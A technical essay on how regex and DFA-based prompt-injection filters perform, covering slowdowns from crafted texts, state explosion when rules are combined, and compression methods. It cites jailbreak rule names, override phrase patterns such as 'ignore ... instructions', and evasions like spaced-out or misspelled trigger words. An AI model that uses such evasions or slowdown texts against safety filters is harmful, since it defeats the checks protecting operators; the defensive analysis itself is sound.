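Turoňová and colleagues looked for texts that slow down engines like RE2. They concentrated on counted repetition, in which a pattern specifies how many times something must occur. One example is the rule `%[^\x0d\x0a]{1000}` from Snort, a program that scans network traffic for attacks. It matches a percent sign followed by a thousand characters other than line breaks. To detect a match, a DFA must keep track of the position of every percent sign among the last thousand characters, so it needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. A lazy DFA doesn't build them in advance, but a text with percent signs in constantly changing positions forces it to create a new state at almost every character, so storing states doesn't help.

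Their program, GadgetCA, writes such texts by exploring the DFA of a given regex and steering towards unvisited states that each stand for many NFA states. From a collection of more than 600,000 regexes, the team selected 8,099 whose counted repetitions had upper limits totalling more than 20, and generated a text of about 50 megabytes for each. They compared the matching times with the average time for random text of the same length.

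| Engine | Average on random text (seconds) | Regexes over 10 seconds | Regexes over 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE2 | 0.14 | 1,116 | 110 |
| Rust regex crate | 0.07 | 295 | 96 |
| Python | 0.69 | 1,503 | 218 |
| Java | 1.11 | 532 | 242 |
| JavaScript | 0.93 | 1,317 | 211 |

The first two engines don't backtrack, unlike the other three. RE2 took more than ten seconds on about 14% of these regexes, a larger share than Java. However, GadgetCA's texts were designed to slow engines like RE2, and other texts would slow Java more. On one Snort rule with a count of 1,000, RE2 took 228 seconds and the Rust crate took 97.

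This is consistent with the claim of linear time. Fifty megabytes in 228 seconds is about 4.6 microseconds per byte, which is slow, but the time per byte doesn't grow with the length of the text. Linear time doesn't guarantee a fast scan, which could surprise some operators.

Su and colleagues' tool causes the same kind of slowdown with 100 kilobytes of text, a length that many current models accept. They criticise the experiment for using 50 megabytes, a length nobody sends as a prompt. On the pattern `.*a.{300}`, which they took from a published software project, RE2 needed 2.2 seconds to search a 100-kilobyte text. At its average speed on random text, it would need about 0.3 milliseconds.

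Su and colleagues also dispute that counting is the only weak point. They tested a regex for medical terms with no counts but about a dozen alternatives that have open gaps between words. RE2's automaton for it can reach 1,087,951 states, and scanning a 100-kilobyte text took 2.3 seconds. Turoňová and colleagues had found such cases to be very rare. About six of the 435,166 regexes they tested with no counts or only small ones took RE2 more than ten seconds. Both results can be true, since most regexes in ordinary software have few gaps. Prompt filters may have more, because gaps are a natural way to link two halves of an attack phrase, as OpenRouter's dan_jailbreak and identity_hijack rules do.

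These attacks are still much weaker than those on backtracking engines. A non-backtracking engine takes a few seconds to scan a hostile text of 100 kilobytes, while a backtracking engine can take months to scan fifty a's and an exclamation mark.

A precompiled DFA is immune to the attack only because the rules that allow it fail to compile. A compiler given a rule that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states runs out of memory or time on the operator's machine before any user has sent a prompt, and the operator has to rewrite the rule. With a lazy DFA, the same rule compiles and may work well for years until someone sends text that exploits it. I think failing early is an advantage for a security filter, though it is a nuisance for anyone who needs the rule.

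Operators who prefer a lazy engine can get a similar warning from a quick test that Turoňová and colleagues used, which builds the DFA for each regex and stops at 1,000 states. Of roughly 2,000 regexes that GadgetCA had slowed down in non-backtracking engines, only 24 had DFAs with fewer than 1,000 states.

The finding also applies to MuleSoft's prompt filter, which runs patterns written by customers on a shared gateway. MuleSoft chose the Rust crate because it guarantees linear-time matching, and concludes that customers' patterns can't harm the gateway's performance or availability. Linear time rules out the exponential cases, but a pattern with a large repetition count can still make each byte take thousands of times longer to process, and the gateway accepts payloads of up to one megabyte by default. MuleSoft's conclusion therefore also depends on limits on pattern size and scanning time.

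### Features that these engines leave out

RE2 and the Rust crate support neither backreferences nor lookaround, which checks the text before or after a match without including it. For example, the lookaround pattern `root access(?! denied)` matches "root access" except where " denied" follows, which could prevent some false alarms in a filter.

A finite automaton can handle lookaround on its own, but not backreferences. A DFA could handle the example by waiting a few characters before it reports a match. But in general, lookaround can add many states, and docs.rs lists it among the features that nobody knows how to implement efficiently. Some engines compromise. According to Su and colleagues, grep accepts backreferences but switches to a backtracking matcher for them, so the guarantee doesn't hold for those patterns.

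Published prompt rules seem to have little need for backtracking, since a DFA could recognise all 33 of OpenRouter's. If a rule needs context, the filter can match the phrase with the automaton and check the surrounding words in ordinary code.

### Many rules in one pass

Many filters run a list of regexes one after another, so each new rule adds another scan of the text. Two open-source projects have moved away from this design.

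One is openhuman, an AI assistant that checks each prompt against six rules. It applies them to three normalised copies of the prompt, one with all whitespace removed, so it used to make 18 separate regex calls. In May 2026 the project accepted a change titled *perf(prompt_injection): batch detection rules via RegexSet, drop dead compact scan* (mysma-9403, 2026). The new version uses the Rust crate's RegexSet, which searches for several patterns in a single scan, and needs only three passes.

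The developer rejected the simpler option of joining the six patterns with vertical bars because the result would not show which rule had matched, and each rule adds a different amount to the prompt's risk score. A RegexSet returns the numbers of the matching rules but not where they matched, so a filter that redacts text would need another search.

The first draft also dropped the copy without whitespace, on the assumption that every rule required spaces between words. An automated code review flagged that some rules are single words, so the filter would now miss "j a i l b r e a k". The developer restored the third pass and added a test for it. Another new test sends one trigger for each rule, because a numbering mistake in a combined set could disable a rule without any visible error.

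The developer published no timings, and cutting the number of passes to a sixth may not cut the time to a sixth. The crate can skip quickly through text when it searches for a single pattern with a distinctive literal, and a combined set may lose some of that speed. In the worst case, the lazy DFA falls back to NFA simulation, and one pass with six patterns takes about as long as six passes with one pattern each. Only a precompiled table keeps the time per byte fixed as the set grows.

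The other project is a Java library. Ratnikau explains in *JGuardrails 1.0.0* that its jailbreak detector had 95 regexes and could run all of them on a single request. Many were plain phrases such as "bypass safety filter", so he moved these to an Aho–Corasick automaton, which finds all of them in one pass. Patterns with alternatives or optional words stayed in the regex engine. The library runs both matchers and reports the match that begins earlier in the text.

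Ratnikau puts the library's total delay at 1 to 5 milliseconds but gives no figure for the old version. After the change, the time spent matching literals no longer depends on how many there are, and literals can no longer cause backtracking. The remaining patterns run one by one in a Java regex engine, so a single badly written one could still stall the filter.

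## Why the number of states grows, and when it explodes

A precompiled DFA is practical only if its table fits in memory. The size of the table depends less on the number of rules than on their form. A thousand fixed phrases produce a table of moderate size, while twenty rules of the form "this phrase, then anything, then that phrase" can require a gigabyte or far more.

The smallest DFA puts two texts in separate states exactly when some continuation would complete a match after one but not the other. The number of states therefore depends on how many differences between earlier texts can still affect a match.

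Most of the counts below treat each phrase as a single symbol. A stands for a phrase such as "ignore", B for one such as "instructions", and any other symbol for text outside the phrases. Real phrases take several bytes, so their totals differ, sometimes by a large factor.

### Memory per state

The figures here allow four bytes for each of a state's 256 table entries, or 1,024 bytes per state, because a two-byte entry can distinguish only 65,536 states. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Regular Expression Matching for Deep Packet Inspection* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2006) uses the number of states as its main measure of memory, because the number of transitions is proportional to it. A small automaton can use smaller entries. With 617 states, ten bits per entry are enough, and the table takes 192 KB.

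Even a 500-state table is too big for the first-level cache, a processor's fastest memory. *Hyperflex* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts the table at about 500 KB and notes that the cache usually holds less than 64 KB. At 1,024 bytes per state, 64 KB holds 64 states.

### Fixed phrases add

With the Aho–Corasick method, 1,000 phrases of 30 bytes need at most 30,001 states, or about 31 MB with four-byte entries. Another 30-byte phrase adds at most 30 states, whatever the list already contains, because overlapping partial matches don't require extra states.

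Intrusion-detection rules are often more complex. AbuHmed, Mohaisen and Nyang (2008), in *A Survey on Deep Packet Inspection for Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that a few hundred regex patterns typically yield tens of thousands of states and use hundreds of megabytes of memory. These two figures don't quite match, because at 1,024 bytes per state, tens of thousands of states take only tens of megabytes.

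### A gap of any length multiplies

The rule "A, then anything, then B" needs three states on its own: no A yet, A seen, and matched. Suppose a filter combines two such rules, with first phrases A₁ and A₂ and second phrases B₁ and B₂, and stops at the first match. B₁ completes a match only if A₁ has already appeared, and B₂ only if A₂ has, so the automaton must track which first phrases it has seen. It therefore needs five states: one for each set of first phrases seen so far (none, A₁ only, A₂ only, or both) and one for a match.

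With k rules there are 2ᵏ such sets, so the combined DFA has 2ᵏ + 1 states, and each new rule roughly doubles that number. Separate automata would need only 3k states in total. A filter that keeps scanning after a match and records which rules have matched needs 3ᵏ states, because each rule can be in any of its three conditions independently of the others.

| Rules | States in separate DFAs | One DFA that stops at the first match | Its memory | One DFA that remembers every match |
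|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 KB | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 33 | 34 KB | 243 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,025 | 1.05 MB | 59,049 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,048,577 | 1.07 GB | about 3.5 billion |

The number of states explodes only when the rules begin with different phrases. If all twenty rules begin with "ignore", the automaton only has to record whether "ignore" has occurred, and three states are enough.

The number of states grows further when the automaton reads phrases letter by letter. For each set of first phrases it has already seen, it needs separate states to track its progress through the phrases it must match next. With twenty rules, ten letters in every phrase and no shared beginnings, each set needs 181 states. The total is about 190 million states, or 194 GB, while twenty separate automata would need 420 states in total.

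*A Hybrid Finite Automaton for Practical Deep Packet Inspection* (Becchi and Crowley, 2007) shows the copying in a small example. The patterns `ab.*cd` and `efgh` need five states each, but their combined DFA has 13 because it holds two copies of the four states that track `efgh`, one for before "ab" has occurred and one for after. Likewise, adding one rule with an unlimited gap to the list of 1,000 phrases would raise the number of states from 30,001 to about 60,000.

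The number of states grows linearly with the number of gaps in a single rule. Each gap adds one more copy of the other rules, and because the rule's phrases must occur in order, the automaton only records how far it has got. Becchi and Crowley's description of the growth as linear is wrong for gaps in different rules, because those can be passed in any order. Yu and colleagues give the number of sets of partial matches for l rules with x gaps each as (x + 1)ˡ. One of their examples, the internet radio pattern `membername.*session.*player`, has two gaps. Ten such rules with different phrases would need 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, sets of partial matches. Some Snort rules have as many as six gaps.

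### Gaps of limited length

Rule writers have a good reason to limit the gap between two suspicious phrases, since the phrases are stronger evidence close together than ten pages apart. But the limit adds states rather than saving them, because the automaton must record where the first phrase occurred as well as whether it did. The number of added states depends on whether the limit is exact.

An automaton for the rule "A, then exactly two symbols, then B" must record which of the last three symbols were As. The oldest determines whether a B now would complete a match, and the other two determine the same for a B one or two symbols later. Each of the three either is or isn't an A, which gives eight combinations, and the match adds a ninth state. A gap of exactly n symbols takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 states, which is 2,049 for a gap of ten, about 2.1 million for twenty and 2.2 trillion for forty.

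Yang, Cheng and Wang (2010), in *Two-phase Pattern Matching for Regular Expressions in Intrusion Detection Systems*, say this form is a common cause of state explosion in practice. *Software-Hardware Codesign for Efficient In-Memory Regular Pattern Matching* (2022) describes the problem in terms of counters. A counted repetition is counter-ambiguous if some text can bring the automaton to the same point in the pattern with two different counts. One counter is not enough to track such a repetition.

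A gap of at most n needs far fewer states. If a B is close enough to an older A, it is also close enough to the newest one, so the automaton only has to track the latest A. It needs a state for each distance from 0 to n, one for "no A in range" and one for a match, which makes n + 3 in all. A gap of at least n needs the same number, because only the oldest A matters.

A rule that looks for "ignore", then up to forty characters, then "instructions" is of the "at most" kind. The gap is only there to allow for words such as "all of your previous", so its exact length doesn't matter. The rule needs 43 states in the simplified count, but about 600 when the words are spelled out in letters, because the automaton may be partway through either word at almost any distance from the last "ignore".

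With exact gaps, by contrast, spelling reduces the number of states. Two occurrences of "ignore" can't end fewer than six letters apart, which rules out most combinations of positions. A gap of exactly forty characters allows 48,804 combinations instead of 2.2 trillion, although tracking partial matches of the word multiplies this by a small factor. The number of states still grows exponentially with the length of the gap. Becchi and Crowley estimate that `prefix.{100}suffix` would need well over a million states, but counting combinations as above gives more than 100 billion.

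### Several limited gaps together

One rule that allows a gap of at most forty between two phrases adds few states, but the number of states grows rapidly when a DFA combines a few such rules. Each rule starts its own count when its first phrase appears, and the DFA needs a separate state for every combination of counts.

With two rules, the automaton has 1,724 states: 1 in which neither count is running, 2 × 41 = 82 in which one is running, 41 × 40 = 1,640 in which both are running, and 1 for the match. The third figure is 41 × 40 rather than 41 × 41 because two first phrases can't end at the same position.

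| Rules | States with unlimited gaps | States with gaps of at most 40 | Memory for the limited gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 43 | 44 KB |
| 2 | 5 | 1,724 | 1.8 MB |
| 3 | 9 | 69,005 | 71 MB |
| 4 | 17 | 2,696,326 | 2.8 GB |

Limiting the gap makes each rule more precise, but it turns 17 states into 2.7 million.

Fixed phrases also multiply the number of states when they share a DFA with a limited-gap rule. While it counts the distance from the last A, the automaton also has to track its position in every phrase on the list. Adding one rule with a gap of at most forty to the 1,000 phrases can raise the total from 30,001 states to about 795,000, or from 31 MB to 814 MB. The same rule with an unlimited gap would only double the original total.

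These counts are for the smallest possible DFA, and a compiler may run out of memory before it produces that DFA. For a gap of at most forty characters, the number of sets built along the way depends on how the compiler expands the repetition. If it writes forty optional characters in a row, as in `.?.?.?`, the newest A occupies every NFA state that any older A occupies, and the subset construction produces only 41 sets for the gap. If it nests the options instead, as in `(.(.(.)?)?)?`, each recent A occupies its own state, and the subset construction can produce about a trillion sets, which minimisation would later merge into 43 states. With a first phrase as long as "ignore", the nested form would produce tens of thousands of sets.

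### Upper bounds

Every NFA with n states has an equivalent DFA with at most 2ⁿ states. Rabin and Scott published this result in 1959, and *Simultaneous Finite Automata* (Sin'ya, Matsuzaki and Sassa, 2013) gives the short proof.

A rule with an exact gap comes as close to this limit as its form allows. The NFA for "A, exactly n symbols, B" has n + 3 states. Its start state is always occupied, and after a match the other states no longer matter, so only the n + 1 states between the start and the match can vary. Every combination of them can occur, so the DFA needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ states before a match and one after it, which gives the 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 states counted above.

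A second bound applies when each rule already has a DFA. A combined automaton can run these DFAs side by side, using one state for each combination of their states, so it needs at most the product of their state counts. Twenty rules with unlimited gaps, each with a three-state DFA, reach this bound of 3²⁰ exactly if the filter remembers every match. Three rules with gaps of at most forty come close, with 69,005 states against a bound of 43³ = 79,507.

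The bound is far too high to be useful for fixed phrases. For a thousand automata of 31 states each, it is 31¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with nearly 1,500 digits, yet 30,001 states are enough. To find out how large a particular set will become, an operator has to compile it or look closely at its gaps.

### Character classes, upper and lower case, and Unicode

A gap may allow only certain characters. Yu and colleagues found that an exact gap makes the number of states explode when its character class overlaps with the phrase before it, because another copy of that phrase can then begin inside the gap. Without an overlap, another copy ends the old match attempt, so the automaton tracks only one attempt at a time.

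Overlapping matches can add many states even to a short rule. TrueFoundry's pattern for an Amazon access key matches AKIA followed by sixteen characters, and a second AKIA can occur among those sixteen. A filter that stops at the first match can ignore the second AKIA and needs 21 states. A filter that reports every match, including overlapping ones, has to count from each AKIA separately and needs more than 1,600 states.

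Ignoring case adds few states by itself. For an ordinary English letter, the compiler adds a second arrow to the same next state, so the table doesn't grow. Unicode's rules also pair s with ſ, an old form of the letter that takes two bytes in UTF-8, and k with the sign for the unit kelvin, which takes three. An automaton that reads bytes therefore needs one extra state at each s and two at each k. The word "instructions" has two s's and no k, so it needs two extra states.

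The indirect effect can be much larger. The pattern `DAN[a-z ]{40}now` requires exactly forty lowercase letters or spaces between the two words. DAN in capitals can't occur in that gap, so the automaton tracks only one match attempt at a time. If the rule ignores case, "dan" can occur in the gap and start a new attempt before the first one ends. The automaton must then track overlapping attempts, and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the gap.

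Unicode also increases the number of states needed for a gap of forty characters, because the automaton has to track which bytes may follow partway through a multi-byte character. To accept all valid UTF-8 and nothing else, it needs seven extra states at each position in the gap, which turns the 43 states into more than 300. Narrower classes such as `\w`, whose characters lie in scattered ranges, need still more. A compiler can avoid these extra states by counting bytes instead of characters, but Chinese characters usually take three bytes each, so a forty-byte gap holds only thirteen of them.

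### Which intrusion-detection rules explode

Yu and colleagues studied regexes from three programs that inspect network traffic: 1,555 from Snort, 70 from the Linux L7-filter, which identifies network protocols, and 2,781 from the intrusion detector Bro. They sorted the patterns by form and worked out how the DFA for a single pattern grows. In the table, k is the number of characters in the phrases and j is the length limit. A caret anchors a pattern to the start of the input.

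| Form of the pattern | Example | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | `ABCD` | k + 1 |
| Unlimited gap | `AB.*CD` | k + 1 |
| Anchored, with a limited gap | `^AB.{j}CD` | Proportional to k × j |
| Anchored, with a repeated character that the gap can also match | `^A+[A-Z]{j}D` | Proportional to k + j² |
| Not anchored, with an exact gap | `AB.{j}CD` | Proportional to k + 2ʲ |

They also put unanchored patterns in the exponential group if the patterns require *at least* j characters from an overlapping class. That is too pessimistic for a filter that only needs to know whether a match exists, because tracking the oldest A is enough here too.

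The number of states can grow with the square of a repeat count, which is easy to overlook. Snort's rule `^SEARCH\s+[^\n]{1024}` matches SEARCH, some whitespace and then 1,024 characters other than line breaks. A space after SEARCH can belong to the whitespace or count as one of the 1,024 characters. The automaton has to allow for every way of dividing a long run of spaces, which takes about 1,024², or a million, states. Prompt rules often contain `\s+`, and a counted gap directly after it could create the same ambiguity.

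Large counts are common in Snort because many of its rules detect buffer overflows, attacks that send a program more data than it has reserved space for. One rule matches the command AUTH followed by whitespace and a hundred characters without a line break. Yu and colleagues found that 53.8% of Snort's patterns had a fixed length restriction of this sort. About four-fifths of these were anchored and did not make the number of states explode, but the rest, about 11% of all the patterns, did.

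Becchi and Crowley found a higher figure: 25% of 982 distinct Snort regexes contained long counted repetitions, and they concluded that no DFA of reasonable size could represent any of these. They disagree with Yu and colleagues about the anchors. Most of Snort's anchored patterns use a setting that lets the caret match at the start of every line, so new match attempts can begin throughout the text. Yu and colleagues reply, in effect, that a line break also ends the previous attempt. This is true only if the gap can't contain a line break, as in the SEARCH rule. If it can, old and new attempts overlap, and the anchor does little to limit the number of states.

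Becchi and Crowley also tried to compile several groups of Snort rules. Four groups, with only 18 to 45 rules each, contained counts of 20 to 1,024 characters. Their NFAs had 1,952 to 8,871 states, but Becchi and Crowley stopped the subset construction after it had produced ten million states. Even compiling the counted rules one at a time did not help.

Other rule sets are far easier to compile. Yu and colleagues compiled 648 of Bro's patterns for web traffic into a single DFA with 6,218 states. That is fewer than ten states per pattern, because the patterns did not interfere with one another. Colleagues at Cisco told Becchi and Crowley about private rule sets in which 14% of the rules had unlimited gaps and only 1% had counted repetitions.

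A small share of the patterns can account for most of the states. *Succinct Determinisation of Counting Automata via Sphere Construction (Technical Report)* (2019) gives DFA sizes for a collection of regexes with counted repetition. The median was 41 states, but the mean was 4,543, and another 238 conversions timed out. An operator who estimates the size of a full rule set by scaling up from a sample could therefore be badly wrong.

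### What happens when patterns are merged one at a time

In *Deterministic vs. Non Deterministic Finite Automata in Automata Processing*, Siddique, Tracy and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the growth comes from single patterns and how much from combining them. Using a public collection of benchmarks, they first built a separate minimised DFA for each pattern and compared these with NFAs they had simplified by merging states with identical outgoing transitions.

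| Benchmark | Patterns | NFA states in total | DFA states in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 2,348 | 143,000 | 196,000 |
| ClamAV (virus signatures) | 14,300 | 848,000 | 851,000 |
| Brill (rules for labelling parts of speech) | 5,946 | 116,000 | 126,000 |
| Hamming (text with some letters changed) | 1,000 | 108,000 | 108,000 |
| Levenshtein (letters changed, added or removed) | 1,000 | 106,000 | 735,000 |

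For most patterns, a DFA built for that pattern alone was no larger than its NFA. Siddique and colleagues then added patterns to one automaton step by step and minimised it each time. The DFAs for Snort, ClamAV and Brill grew in proportion to their NFAs. Those for Hamming and Levenshtein grew exponentially, although the DFAs for individual Hamming patterns had been no larger than their NFAs.

The reassuring result for Snort is weak evidence about the rules that troubled Becchi and Crowley. The separate DFAs for all 2,348 patterns had 196,000 states in total, so the benchmark can't contain a rule that needs ten million. Becchi and Crowley had complained in 2007 that earlier evaluations left such rules out. Siddique and colleagues also say, citing Yu and colleagues, that 20% of Snort's DFAs grow exponentially, but that figure is a share of the patterns with length restrictions, not of all patterns.

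They also found linear growth for a synthetic benchmark called DotStar, named after the notation for an unlimited gap. This is consistent with the 2ᵏ count, because growth can look linear when few of the merged patterns contain such gaps or when the gaps follow the same first phrase.

The Levenshtein result may be the most useful one for a prompt filter. Attackers misspell words on purpose, so a rule writer might want an automaton that accepts "ignore" with any one letter changed, added or missing. The DFA for one such pattern has about seven times as many states as its NFA, and merging many of these patterns makes the number of states explode. OpenRouter instead handles scrambled words in a separate check.

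### What to expect from prompt rules

Nobody appears to have published a count of DFA states for a set of prompt-injection rules. The intrusion-detection figures are not a reliable substitute, because the rules serve different purposes. The Snort patterns that cause state explosion mostly check the length of a field to detect overflows. Prompt-injection rules rarely need to match exactly a hundred characters, and their gaps are more likely to be unlimited or to have only an upper limit.

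In OpenRouter's list, the forget_instructions rule needs about 65 states if the compiler spells out the alternatives. If all 31 rules without gaps are about that size, together they need about 2,000 states. The unlimited gap in dan_jailbreak doubles this to about 4,000. The gap of at most forty characters in identity_hijack can multiply that by about forty, to roughly 170,000 states or 170 MB.

An ordinary server could hold that table, although most of it would not fit in the processor's fast caches. A second rule like identity_hijack, with a different opening phrase, could multiply the total by up to forty again, to several million states and several gigabytes. Adding thirty more rules like forget_instructions would only about double the total.

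## Ways to shrink the automaton without changing what it matches

A compiler can shrink a DFA's transition table by creating fewer states or by storing fewer transitions per state. Storing fewer transitions often cuts the table to about a tenth of its size, but the table can still be too large if the number of states explodes. Twenty rules with unlimited gaps can need 194 GB, which would shrink only to about 19 GB. Becchi and Crowley point out that most of these methods start from a finished DFA, so they can't help if the compiler runs out of memory while building it.

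### Grouping rules

A compiler can avoid most of the state explosion by dividing the rules into groups and building a separate DFA for each. Together the DFAs find the same matches as a single DFA would, but each one reads the whole text, so the scan makes one look-up per group for each character. *Exploring efficient grouping algorithms in regular expression matching* (Xu, Su and Chen, 2018) describes grouping as a direct way to solve state explosion.

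In this example, a filter has twenty rules of the form "A, then anything, then B", with forty different phrases, and stops at the first match. A DFA for five of these rules needs 2⁵ + 1 = 33 states, so splitting the twenty rules into four DFAs of five rules each takes 132 states and four look-ups per character. The last two columns of the table assume ten-letter phrases with no shared beginnings.

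| Groups | Look-ups per character | States, one symbol per phrase | States, ten letters per phrase | Memory, ten letters per phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,048,577 | about 190 million | 194 GB |
| 2 | 2 | 2,050 | 186,370 | 191 MB |
| 4 | 4 | 132 | 5,892 | 6 MB |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 770 | 0.8 MB |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 420 | 0.4 MB |

The first split saves the most, cutting the memory to a thousandth. Going beyond four groups saves little more, and each extra group slows the scan.

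These twenty rules are all alike, so it doesn't matter which ones share a group. For mixed rule sets, Yu and colleagues wrote a program that chooses the groups. It first tests whether each pair of rules interacts, meaning that their combined DFA has more states than their separate DFAs have in total. It starts a group with the rule that interacts with the fewest others, then repeatedly adds the remaining rule that interacts with the fewest members of the group, compiling the group after each addition. When the DFA exceeds a size limit, the program starts a new group.

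Testing rules in pairs can miss growth that appears only in larger groups. The rules `a.*b` and `c.*d` need five states together and six separately, so they don't interact by this definition, but twenty such rules together need more than a million states. The size limit prevents the program from building such a group.

Yu and colleagues tried four limits on the 70 patterns of the Linux L7-filter:

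| Largest DFA allowed (states) | Groups | Total states | Time to group and compile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 617 | 10 | 4,267 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 6,181 | 12.6 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 9,307 | 29.1 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 29,986 | 54.5 |

Reducing the number of groups from ten to five adds 45% to the total, but reducing it from four to three more than triples the total. With three groups, the scanner processed about 700 megabits per second. The pattern library that L7-filter used at the time processed between 1 and 3.4 megabits per second, because it ran the 70 patterns one by one and could read the same text repeatedly. The three DFAs took 13.6 MB, about eight times as much memory as that library.

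Grouping also makes updates faster. A new rule joins the group it interacts with least, and the other groups' tables stay the same. For a set of 222 Bro patterns, this update took less than a second on average.

OpenRouter's 33 prompt-injection rules would be easy to split between two DFAs. A single DFA for all of them might need 170,000 states, mainly because of the identity_hijack rule. If the compiler gives that rule its own DFA, the two DFAs together should need only several thousand states, but the filter would do two look-ups per character instead of one.

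### Rules that explode on their own

Grouping can't help with a rule whose automaton is too large by itself. Yu and colleagues rewrite some of these rules so that the automaton tracks only one match attempt at a time. For example, rewriting Snort's AUTH rule reduces its automaton from more than 10,000 states to 106. The new automaton no longer reports overlapping matches, but a filter that blocks a request at the first match doesn't need them.

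However, the rewritten expression they print also misses some texts entirely. If an attacker types AAUTH, the automaton reads a second A instead of a U and returns to its start state, even though that A begins AUTH. An operator who rewrites rules by hand should therefore test the new versions against the originals.

### Hybrid automata

Becchi and Crowley build a hybrid automaton without changing the patterns, by stopping the subset construction wherever it would cause a state explosion. For a rule with an unlimited gap, they stop at the NFA state that loops during the gap. The part before the gap goes into one DFA, called the head, and the part after it becomes a separate small automaton, called a tail. The tail stays inactive until the head matches the rule's first phrase.

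For the twenty rules with ten-letter phrases, the head would search for the first phrase of every rule and need 201 states. Each tail would search for one rule's second phrase and need 11 states, for a total of 421. The scan makes one look-up per character, plus one for each tail that has started. An attacker who includes all the first phrases can raise this to 21 look-ups per character, but the scan time remains linear in the length of the text.

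If the gap allows any character, each tail needs to start only once, because it then searches all the remaining text. If the gap excludes a character that the second phrase can contain, starting once isn't always enough. Becchi and Crowley give the pattern `ax[^x]*axb`, whose gap excludes x, and the text "axaxaxb". A tail that starts after the first "ax" fails at the fifth letter, but one that starts after the second "ax" finds a match. Prompt rules could have this problem if the gap must stay on one line but the second phrase accepts any whitespace, including line breaks.

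The largest test set had 329 Snort rules, most of them with gaps. To avoid an explosion in the number of states, Becchi and Crowley had to spread these rules over 31 ordinary DFAs. Together these had 71,234 states and needed 31 look-ups per byte. The hybrid had 70,782 states, so it saved almost no memory, but it was faster. On recorded network traffic it had an average of 1.009 active states, and never more than five. Prompts might start tails more often, since common words such as "ignore" may begin a rule.

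The hybrid automaton handles counted repetitions with a counter instead of a chain of states. For one set of 18 Snort rules on which the subset construction had failed, the hybrid needed 514 states and ten counters. In all the Snort rules tested, the count came at the end of the pattern, where one counter per rule is enough. When a second phrase must follow the first after an exact gap, the program needs a separate count for every recent occurrence of the first phrase.

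### Automata with flags and counters

An extended finite automaton (XFA) is a single DFA with a few variables that it can set and test. For the rule "A, then anything, then B", the variable is a flag that the automaton sets when it finds A. When it finds B, it reports a match only if the flag is set.

For twenty such rules, the XFA uses twenty bits to record which first phrases have appeared, so it needs no extra copies of its states. It has to recognise forty phrases, which takes at most 401 states if each phrase has ten letters. The scan makes one look-up per character and does a little extra work whenever it completes a phrase.

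A simple flag can report a false match when phrases can overlap. For example, it would report that the pattern `ab.*bc` matches "abc", even though the b can't belong to both phrases. The compiler has to detect such cases and delay setting the flag.

Other kinds of gap need different variables. For a gap of at most forty characters, the automaton can store the position of the latest A and check the distance when B appears. Three such rules need 69,005 states in an ordinary DFA, but only three stored positions in an XFA. For an exact gap, the automaton can keep one bit for each recent position, which adds some work for every character.

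If the filter pauses between chunks of text, it must save these variables along with the current state. *Treating Insomnia, Amnesia, and Acalculia in Regular Expression Matching* (Quesada, Berzal and Cortijo, 2011) describes a similar tool, DotStar, which attaches status bits to the states of a compact automaton.

### Merging bytes into classes

Two bytes belong to the same class if, from each state, both lead to the same next state. The compiler can then store one column of the transition table per class, plus a list that gives each byte's class.

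The automaton for `DAN` and `(A|E)ND` has five classes: D, A, E, N and everything else. With seven states, it needs a table of 7 × 5 = 35 entries, plus a 256-entry list that gives each byte's class. The full table has 1,792 entries. The scan needs one extra look-up per byte, but this adds little time because the list fits into 256 bytes and stays in the processor's fastest cache.

The reduction depends on how many different characters the rules contain. A thousand thirty-character phrases made up of only lowercase letters and spaces need at most 28 classes, which shrinks the table from 31 MB to 3.4 MB. Ignoring case adds almost no classes, since a capital letter joins the class of its lowercase form. Rules with ranges of Unicode characters need more classes because they distinguish between more bytes.

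Some compilers go further and divide the states into several sets, each with its own byte classes. Two bytes can then share a class in one set even if they behave differently in another.

### Default transitions

The rows of a DFA's transition table are often nearly identical, because most bytes don't continue any partial match and lead back to a few states near the start. In a delayed-input DFA (D²FA), each state stores only the transitions that differ from those of some other state, plus a default transition to that state to cover the rest. The failure links of an Aho–Corasick automaton work the same way.

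The seven-state automaton for `DAN` and `(A|E)ND` can be stored like this:

| State | Transitions it stores | Default transition |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | All 256 | None |
| q1 | A to q4 | q0 |
| q2 | N to q5 | q0 |
| q4 | N to q6 | q0 |
| q5 | D to q7 | q0 |
| q6 | None | q5 |
| q7 | None | q1 |

This takes 260 ordinary transitions and 6 default ones, 85% fewer than the original 1,792. But some bytes now need several steps. If the automaton is in q6 and reads an A, it finds no transition for A there, goes to q5, finds none there, and goes to q0, where the transition for A leads to q2. If q6 and q7 each store one transition of their own and default directly to q0, the total rises to 268, but no byte needs more than two steps.

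Each step can also take longer than in a full table. A state that stores only some transitions has to record which byte each one is for, and the scanner has to search among them.

*Fast Practical Compression of Deterministic Finite Automata* (Bille, Gørtz and Pedersen, 2023) describes the standard way to choose default transitions. This method counts the transitions each pair of states has in common, then links the states into a tree with the largest possible total overlap. One variant limits how many default transitions a single byte can require. Another allows default transitions only to states closer to the start state, so a text of n bytes never takes more than 2n steps.

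Comparing every pair is slow, because a million states form half a trillion pairs. Bille and colleagues speed this up by looking for states that are probably similar. Their program picks eight random bytes and groups states that have the same next state for all eight. It then pairs each state with a random member of its group and repeats the process 512 times with different bytes. It fully compares only these pairs and those that include the start state.

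Tests of the method used rules from three intrusion-detection systems, Snort, Suricata and Zeek (formerly Bro), with DFAs of about a thousand to a million states. Without a limit on default transitions, the method was up to ten times as fast as the standard one on the largest DFAs and compressed them about as well. Most DFAs shrank to around 10% of their original transitions, and many to less than 5%.

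The variant limited to 2n steps gave less consistent results. On Suricata's larger DFAs, the fast method produced automata twice the size of those from the slow method. On Zeek's largest DFAs, about half the transitions remained. The tests measured compression time and size but not scanning speed, so they don't show how much a filter would slow down.

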